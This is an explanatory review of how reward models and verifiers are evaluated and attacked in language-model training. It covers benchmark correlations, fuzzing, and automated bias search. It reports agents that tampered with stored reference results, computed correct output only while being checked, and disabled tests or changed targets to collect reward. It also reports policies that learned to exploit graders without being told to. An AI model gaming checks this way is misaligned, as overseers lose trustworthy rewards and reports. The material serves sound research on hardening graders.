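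The labels come from different sources. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks whether each answer complies. All four answers to such a prompt come from the same model, so a grader can't score well just by recognising the better model's writing. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on which answer was right, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. The team also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, so it drew answers from 20 models.

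To check how well a benchmark predicts the results of optimisation, experimenters score several graders on it, optimise a policy against each, and correlate the benchmark scores with the results. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, or the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank orders. Both run from −1 to 1.

### Accuracy, rankings and weakest areas

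In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) made this check with human votes as the gold reward. Their benchmark includes 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. It also has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model.

Frick and colleagues selected nine popular reward models, most of which had scored highly on the original RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers built training pairs with the answer it scored highest as the better one and an answer of random rank as the worse one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

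Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor of these votes. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 models whose answers it judged, and compared that ranking with the human one. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between the two rankings predicted almost nothing about the trained policies. Training uses the grader's judgements of individual pairs, but a grader can mislabel many pairs and still put 20 models in the right order, because its mistakes can cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

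Researchers who evaluate machine translation already make this distinction. They test a metric both on individual outputs and on rankings of whole systems, because success at one does not guarantee success at the other (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). Researchers who work on reward models and those who work on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other. In Gehrmann's citation analysis, fewer than 10% of the papers that each field cites come from the other.

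Frick and colleagues also tried different ways of combining a grader's scores on six categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. They put the scores on a common scale and took a value at or near the lowest instead of averaging them. For nearly every metric, the forecast improved as this value moved closer to the lowest score, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. They reason that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training, however well the grader does elsewhere. Gehrmann cites this result to argue for leaderboards that expose shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

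The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With nine graders, an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, and 0.80 was the highest correlation among many combinations of metric and quantile. The trained policies' Arena scores were also close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216 with margins of error of about 10 points, and the untrained Llama scored 1178. The reward models scored only answers from the untrained policy, so the test included no outputs that their own rewards had encouraged.

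### Equal accuracy, different policies

In the same year, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much accuracy leaves unexplained. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each of the ten, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair they calculated

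(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised against the gold reward itself. A value of 1 means that the proxy served as well as the gold reward, and 0 means that it brought no improvement.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

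This would be surprising if graders only made random errors. Return to the case that Gao and colleagues considered, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Let f be the fraction of any rise in the proxy score that also appears in the gold score, and let a be the grader's accuracy on random pairs of answers. Wen and colleagues computed the relation between the two numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

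f = sin²(180° × (a − ½))

An accuracy of 60% gives f = 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. In this model, two graders with the same accuracy would do equally well under optimisation, but accuracy doesn't measure whether an optimiser will find a grader's errors. Some of the real pairs fell well away from the predicted curve. With one reward model as the gold reference, the gold score hardly fell under best-of-n, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

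Wen and colleagues then varied the test to see what made it more predictive. The quality of the answers mattered more than taking them from the policy to be optimised, which did not consistently help. For best-of-n, the most predictive items paired a middling chosen answer with a poor rejected one. For PPO, they paired an excellent answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further and the grader has to distinguish between good answers. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations from about 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.67.

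The subject of the prompts was a less reliable guide. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n results on those prompts, but at only 0.15 with the PPO results. A developer who needs a grader for mathematics therefore can't assume that the mathematics score is the right one to use.

### High scores and flat training results

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 on a larger scale. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model, on seven standard tests. The Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and average results was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO:

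| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong ones, on-policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones, on-policy | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

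The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other. Before training, the policy scored 54.1 on the tests in the PPO column.

The benchmark separates very poor graders from decent ones, but it predicts PPO results poorly among the nine strong on-policy graders. The best PPO result came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.5, and the policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 still reached 60.2. Across these nine graders, the benchmark score correlates at −0.26 with the PPO results and at 0.71 with the best-of-16 results, although the best-of-16 correlation drops to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring grader.

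The flat PPO results show that each of the nine graders can support a good policy if training stops at the right time, but not that the graders are equally hard to exploit. Malik and colleagues trained with a KL penalty and report the best intermediate checkpoint from runs with various settings. Choosing the best checkpoint leaves out any later decline, which is where overoptimisation would appear.

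Malik and colleagues call a reward model *on-policy* when it is built on a model from the same lineage as the policy, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually use the term for data produced by the current policy. The nine strong graders all started from versions of Tulu 3 8B and were trained on prompts like those in the PPO runs. Both the shared lineage and the similar prompts mattered. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 (72.6) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and PPO with it reached only 54.5, barely above the policy's score before PPO. Yet the same grader gave the highest score in best-of-16 sampling. The mismatch in lineage seems small, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same base model and differ only in their later training.

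Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters so much. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than use the published reward model itself. Switching to any of the four other evaluations they tried would not have avoided the problem, because scores on those evaluations correlated with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 or more across the 17 reward models and showed the same gap between best-of-n and PPO.

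### Validation studies from 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, which should have made prediction easier. Even so, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

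Shang and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that accuracy counts harmless errors. In this kind of training, an answer generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the grader gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The order is wrong, but training will generally make both answers less likely. Their *harm-aware accuracy* therefore ignores errors in which every rejected answer scores below the average. It usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. It requires samples from the policy, so a grader's score can differ from one policy to another.

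A language-model judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. It might, for instance, prefer a comforting reply because it has bullet points, and a policy can then learn to add bullet points without becoming more comforting. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward rose throughout. They used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations. When RRM-32B chose correctly on RewardBench 2, its explanation failed this check 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

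They then gave credit only when both the choice and the reasoning were right. This stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Among the other six, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking the reasoning still improves the correlation, but by less, and six judges is a very small sample.

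*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that in creative writing, judges that reason before they answer were more accurate on fixed data than judges that don't, at every size tested, but often did worse when they supplied rewards during training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether graders can follow individual users' preferences, reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 between its scores and best-of-n results, and 0.37 between its scores and PPO results. The correlations for two rival benchmarks were 0.14 or lower. The exact values are consistent with a comparison of six graders, which is too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

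The figures from *PRIME* are high compared with these results. Its tasks have right answers, so the benchmark and the training reward measure nearly the same thing. Its verifiers were also deliberately diverse, and a strong correlation is easier to obtain when graders vary widely in ability, as the 113 reward models in the best-of-16 experiment also illustrate. A developer choosing between several good graders faces a much narrower range of ability.

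### Answers that the test does not contain

The main objection to fixed tests is that an optimiser finds different answers from the ones in the test. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) puts it, the policy "drifts to new kinds of answers" during training and may reach some that the grader overrates. Proxy A in the five-output example would pass most tests on ordinary answers, because its faults affect only 4% of them.

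A grader's performance on fixed data can carry over to a changing policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted a judge's scores to match the true rate of correct answers from four other models, froze the judge, and used it to train a new policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The experimenters recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 training answers was correct. Over all 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not found a way to inflate its score. This evidence comes from a short run with a small model.

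The same experiment suggests one reason a better grader may improve a policy only slightly. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Such groups give the policy almost no useful signal, however good the grader is.

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that choosing the answers more carefully would make the tests more predictive. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs, and their results support using wrong answers from many different models. Results from Wen and colleagues support including excellent answers when the grader is meant for PPO. Reporting a grader's performance in its weakest area would reveal a serious gap that a high average could hide. Gehrmann adds that benchmarks should test whether the size of a score is meaningful, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

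Harder items can also give misleading results if the comparison leaves out good graders. The paper introducing a multilingual benchmark reported that reward models struggled on difficult translations and concluded that the field needed more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on the same items. It scored 86% on translations from English to Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% on translations from Chinese to English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

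A fixed set can't include errors that nobody has thought of or generated, and weakest-area scores cover only the areas that the designers chose. A judge that approves an answer consisting of a single colon would lose no points for that flaw on a test in which every rejected answer is a full paragraph.

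## Searching for the worst errors a grader rewards

Supporters of the third view point out that training acts as a search for a grader's mistakes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore describes the policy as an adaptive adversary. Supporters conclude that developers should search for these mistakes before training does, while they are still easy to fix, and report the worst errors they find and how much effort they spent searching.

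Unlike a fixed test, a search can find errors that nobody expected, and the exploits it finds often show what needs repair. But the result depends on the searcher, so a report of three exploits, or none, means little unless it also includes how many candidates the searcher tried and what the searcher knew about the grader.

### Scoring every one-token answer

A search can cover every possible answer only if the set of answers is small. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited answers to a single token, the word or word fragment that language models read and write. They used ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and about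 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

One model gave its highest scores to sensible answers, mostly forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". But non-committal answers such as "depends" scored highly as both the best thing ever and the worst, so a policy could earn reward from them without answering either question. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. On the question about the worst thing, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for the words' emotional tone.

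These questions have no correct answer, so the results show tendencies more than outright exploits. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which compares the order of every pair of items and runs from −1 to 1. On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. Auditing one reward model is therefore little help in predicting how another will behave, even if both serve the same purpose.

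The exhaustive search also covers only one-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers and about two quadrillion three-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues started from some text and repeatedly swapped tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. This method can find high-scoring answers, but it can't show that no others score higher.

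### Fuzzing verifiers

Fuzzing, a standard way of testing software, feeds a program many generated inputs to see which ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray fuzzes separate verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests to another program) and short Python functions. Ray wrote a deliberately buggy version and a strict version of each verifier. A wrong output that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

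Over ten runs, the buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict verifiers accepted none. These percentages are not estimates of how often working verifiers err, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the test cases to trigger them. The more useful result is how much each repair achieved. Ray added the missing checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still got through:

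| Verifier | Wrong outputs tested | Accepted at first | Accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 100 | 28 (marked final answer), 28 (no contradictions), 0 (tight numerical tolerance) |
| Tool calls | 500 | 437 | 374 (tool name), 187 (argument values), 124 (no extra fields), 62 (no duplicates), 0 (exact format) |
| Code | 100 | 55 | 26 (returned value, not printed text), 0 (hidden tests) |

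The order of the checks affects how much credit each one gets. For example, the check for contradictory answers removed nothing, but it came after a requirement that had already removed 72 false positives. It might have looked valuable if Ray had added it first.

Ray also measured how quickly a search can find an exploit using only the reward. The search drew candidates from a fixed pool of templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. It never succeeded against the strict verifiers. The speed reflects the pool as much as the verifiers. If three quarters of the templates were exploits, random draws would also succeed within two queries 94% of the time.

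Reward feedback was enough to make an optimiser converge on templates that exploited the bugs. The optimiser repeatedly kept the highest-scoring templates and altered them. With the buggy maths verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, although the strict verifier accepted only 15% of its final answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward instead, the average was 0.76. Neither experiment involved training a language model.

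Ray then ran some of the cases through existing open-source checkers. The maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number in running text without stating it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A checker built on the algebra program SymPy rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct answers. The tool-call checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Its false-positive rate of zero doesn't show whether it would catch a well-formed but wrong call. Ray therefore recommends reporting the share of inputs a checker could parse alongside its false-positive rate.

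### Letting a language model guess the biases

Fuzzing finds only what its templates can express. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead asked a language model to guess what a reward model might wrongly favour. In their definition, a bias is a feature of an answer that the reward model likes and a trusted judge dislikes. To test a feature A, another language model rewrites answers to add it while changing as little else as possible. R(A) is the average change in reward, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. The feature is a bias if

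R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

A language model reads sampled answers and their rewards, then proposes 64 features that seem more common in high-scoring answers. The system tests these features and keeps the 16 most promising. In each of four further rounds, it asks the model for four variations on each surviving feature and tests again, for a total of 320 candidates.

Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. On new prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. For questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. The team followed this up and found that the reward model favoured answers with invented details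 about such events more generally, whereas the judge preferred those answers in only 15.6% of pairs.

What counts as a bias depends on the judge's opinion, and some of the ten are debatable. One is the reward model's preference for advising a user to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and that preference may well be right.

The most surprising bias was for tripled spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with spelling mistakes, then moved to repeated words and then to extra spacing, although the reward model penalised the first two. A single round of guesses might easily have missed this bias. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, giving each the same 320 candidates. The version with five rounds did best, the one with three came second, and the one that tested all its guesses at once did worst. This ranking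 is tentative because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any results.

To find out what the search misses, the researchers planted biases in a reward model. They added random noise and a bonus for one of three known features, such as bulleted lists. The language model could often name the planted feature even when the noise was much stronger than the bonus. Its success depended more on the sampled answers than on the noise, and was highest when many answers had the feature and many did not. It rarely proposes a feature that the samples never contain. The test used ten trials per setting and covered only the first round of guesses, so it doesn't measure how much of what that round misses is found in later rounds.

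### Editing a bad answer until it wins

Searching for biases means looking for patterns that raise rewards across many answers. A more forceful method takes one bad answer and keeps editing it until the grader scores it above a good one. Tamber and colleagues did this to a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which the model initially scored the chosen answer above all the rejected ones. An attack succeeded if an edited rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one.

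At each step, the attack tested 256 edited versions and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 scored candidates per attack. Attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time with simple edits, such as swapping characters or deleting words, 95.3% with edits guided by the reward model's gradients, and 99.3% with word replacements suggested by a second language model. Sensible word replacements can sometimes improve an answer, so a few of these successes may not be errors by the reward model.

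Tamber and colleagues then trained the reward model to resist several kinds of attack at once. Success rates fell to about 63% for simple edits and 65% for gradient-guided edits, but only to 97% for word replacements. With such a large step budget, the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Word replacements needed an average of 49 steps before the extra training and 83 after. With a smaller budget, many of those attacks would have reached the step limit before succeeding, and the reward model would have looked much safer than it was.

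They also used the more resistant reward models in training, and the resulting policies drifted less from their starting point. In one comparison, a language-model judge preferred the answers of such a policy in 46.3% of cases and those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. The difference is statistically significant but small. It supports the claim that repairing errors found by search improves the trained policy, although the comparison relies on another model's judgement of quality.

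Accuracy on fixed tests did not indicate which reward models were hard to attack. The Skywork-V2 model with 3 billion parameters generally resisted attacks better than the ones with 1 billion and 8 billion.

### Agents that attack verifiers and repair them

In agent tasks, the policy can run programs and change files, so it can attack the grading system as well as write misleading answers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common such weaknesses are by asking three frontier models, which could not see the verifier's code, to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

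Zeng and colleagues then built a system that finds and repairs these faults automatically. It first moves grading to a separate environment that the agent can't alter and copies over only the necessary files. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a model developer's own training, where a separate environment graded the submitted code. There, a model also inspected the submissions that passed and gave zero reward to any it classified as exploits.

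Even with separation, an agent can submit output that fools the tests, so the second stage searches for faults that allow this. An attacking agent reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts per round to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent repairs the verifier. The system accepts a repair only if known legitimate solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

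Later rounds find faults that earlier repairs left open or exposed. In one task that rewarded fast GPU programs, the attacker first tampered with the stored reference results. After repairs closed that route, the attacker computed correct results only while the verifier was checking them, and skipped the work while the verifier was measuring speed. The verifier needed five repairs before three attacks in a row failed.

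To test the repaired verifiers, Zeng and colleagues used stronger models than the ones that had made the repairs. The table shows the percentage of attacks by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded, with three attempts per task:

| Tasks | What the attacker saw | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | Task only | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Terminal Bench (102) | Task and verifier code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
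| KernelBench (53) | Task only | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| KernelBench (53) | Task and verifier code | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| SETA (155) | Task only | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| SETA (155) | Task and verifier code | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |

The repairs greatly reduced attacks by an agent that saw only the task, but an agent that could read the verifier's code still succeeded in most attempts. Later rounds helped less than earlier ones. On Terminal Bench, the success rate of the agent with access to the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 63.1% over the other 13.

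When the attacker could not see the code during the repairs, it found fewer faults, and Opus 5, which could see the code, later succeeded in 91.2% of its attacks. This supports giving the auditor more information than the policy will have, especially if the auditor is the weaker model.

A verifier that rejects everything is impossible to exploit, so an exploit rate needs to be reported with a measure of legitimate success. On Terminal Bench, 93.1% of Opus 5's honest attempts succeeded before the repairs and 91.2% afterwards. When Zeng and colleagues dropped the checks on proposed repairs, the success rate of attacks with access to the code fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success also fell, to 71.2%. The full procedure cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model charges, which omit some calls.

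### Does an instructed attacker overstate the risk?

These agents were all told to cheat, so they may find faults that an ordinary policy would never reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about the biases they report. None of the answers they sampled had triple spaces between words, so a policy would have to produce that spacing by chance before a reward could reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues address this problem by predicting which known flaws a given policy will exploit.

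*ImpossibleRubrics* tests the objection directly. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, and a language model writes the rubric for grading the answers. One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence contains no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%. An attacker that had read the rubric gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence doesn't establish this probability scored 36.

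On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. An exploit counted if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. These rates depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the exploit rate was 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% under three different judge models. Stating the search budget therefore doesn't make two audits comparable if they judge success differently.

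An instructed attacker's success rate poorly predicts how often a rubric will mislead selection among ordinary answers. On a set of 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the attacker beat between 36% and 98% of the rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them. In the best-of-5 test described earlier, which used an ordinary policy on tasks from the same set, the rubric never misled the selection when an honest answer was available.

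*ImpossibleRubrics* notes that the test used only one model to write the rubrics, one rubric per task and one policy. The result doesn't establish that exploits require an adversary, or that the instructed attacker's success rate is an upper limit for reinforcement learning. The perfect record also covers only 13 tasks, so the test could easily have missed an occasional failure.

Training also searches for much longer. Picking the best of five answers moves a policy by at most 0.81 nats, and the policy in this test never learned from its scores. Even the short training run with a calibrated judge in the previous section graded 25,600 answers. An exploit too rare to appear among five samples can appear during training and then spread.

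Experiments with process reward models show that a policy can learn to earn high scores for wrong answers without being instructed to. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The low accuracy is unsurprising for such a small policy, but the grader should not have given wrong answers near-perfect scores. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to changes in style.

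Tests that use instructed attackers can also understate the risk, because models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to attack. In one pilot, *ImpossibleRubrics* asked a model to write a persuasive refusal to answer a question that the evidence clearly settled. In 11 of 36 cases, the model declined and gave the correct answer instead.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search for exploits is evidence only that similar searches would fail. After the repairs to KernelBench, all 159 attacks by Opus 5 failed when it saw only the task. An audit that stopped there would have found no exploits, yet the same model succeeded in 81.1% of its attacks once it could read the verifier's code. The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends partly on how many there were, but the larger problem here is that the model made them without seeing the verifier's code.

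A search can also fail because it restricts the form of the attack. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of incorrect solutions when added to them. The added tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the process reward model Skywork-1.5B, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 on the larger Skywork-7B. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, they lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44.

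Adding tokens failed against the Qwen model, but reinforcement learning still exploited it. When the model supplied the reward, the policy learned to write very little, avoiding errors by leaving out substance. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and Tiwari and colleagues think this is why adding tokens failed. The attack could only add text to a solution that still contained its wrong step, whereas the policy could leave out that step and most of the reasoning around it.

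## Measuring which errors a given policy reaches

The fourth view starts from the policy and treats exploitability as a property of the grader and the policy together, because an attacker and a policy can reach different errors in the same grader. A grader that reads free text probably has more flaws than anyone could list or repair, but a given policy will hit few of them often enough to learn from them.

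Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained eight models against the same faulty grader. Each model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, but it could also edit the problem file and the file that tested the answer. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the task. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were cheats, and repeated the training. This time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

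The models also used different loopholes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without the extra fine-tuning, changed the target to a number it could reach.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difference in programming tasks. Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models more readily went from exploiting the grader on one problem to doing so on others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also reports that which reward model produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the starting policy.

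### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu and colleagues turn this view into a prediction that developers can make before training. They call the share of a policy's answers that follow an error pattern its *propensity*. Exposure is the propensity times the false-positive rate, and multiplying it by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits in each step. Their runs used 32 prompts per step with eight answers each, so

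exposure per step = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

In one run, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, two worthless answers competed:

| Answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often than "{", so testing the judge alone would have made "Thought process:" look like the greater danger. But the policy wrote "{" almost four times as often and exploited it first, at step 40.

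### Fourteen patterns, seven judges and 36 runs

The main experiment covered 14 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols, random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers written by the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of these groups, so their combined exposure is below 0.03 per step even if a judge accepts all 19.

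Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities themselves by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the worthless answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each percentage once. A judge's false-positive rates stay the same across the three versions, so comparing the versions shows whether changing the propensities alone changes which pattern the policy exploits.

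They measured each false-positive rate on 471 problems, using the exact text they had planted. The exact text matters because a judge's rate for one text could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from its average for texts of the same kind. To measure propensity, they drew 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of prompts, about 5% of the number in a training run.

The experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps each. Four judges each graded six runs, one for every combination of policy version and prompt difficulty (hard or easy). Three other judges each graded three runs on hard prompts, and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited if the rate of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

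The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each measure, taken before training, predicted the outcome:

| Measure | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | not applicable | 0.379 |

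AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, each exploited pattern is paired with each unexploited one, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the exploited pattern has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 24 runs contain 9 exploited and 327 unexploited cases, which makes 2,943 pairs. Ranking by exposure put about 77 pairs in the wrong order, and ranking by false-positive rate put about 185 in the wrong order.

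The gap looks small because most of the comparisons are easy. For example, one judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, so any score that includes the false-positive rate correctly ranks all of that judge's patterns near the bottom. Predicting which pattern will be exploited first is harder, and exposure did this correctly twice as often. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

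Accuracy gives all 14 patterns the same score in any one run, so it can't identify a particular flaw. It also failed to identify the risky judges. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further training as a verifier. On ordinary answers from the policy, the verifier was right 97.9% of the time and its parent model 93.3%. Yet the policy, starting from the same three versions, exploited the verifier in all three hard-prompt runs and the parent in only one, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have chosen the judge that was easier to exploit. The verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the parent, and "Thought process:" on 61%, against 37%. The two judges had different prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

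### Predictions made in advance

The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six new versions, each with two planted patterns that together accounted for 3% to 3.8% of the examples. To test exposure against the other measures, they paired the patterns so that the one with the higher exposure had the lower false-positive rate in four runs and the lower propensity in the other two. In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

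These cases were chosen to be clear, with the higher exposure at least 2.2 times the lower one. The team dropped another pair because the disagreement between the measures held in only 55% to 66% of statistical resamples. The result therefore provides little evidence about patterns with similar exposures.

Four more runs repeated earlier training but blocked one pattern with a fixed rule. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Two of the runs blocked the most exposed pattern, which the policy had originally exploited first. In those runs, the policy's first exploit came only 10 and 20 steps later than it had without the block.

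### How soon the first exploit comes

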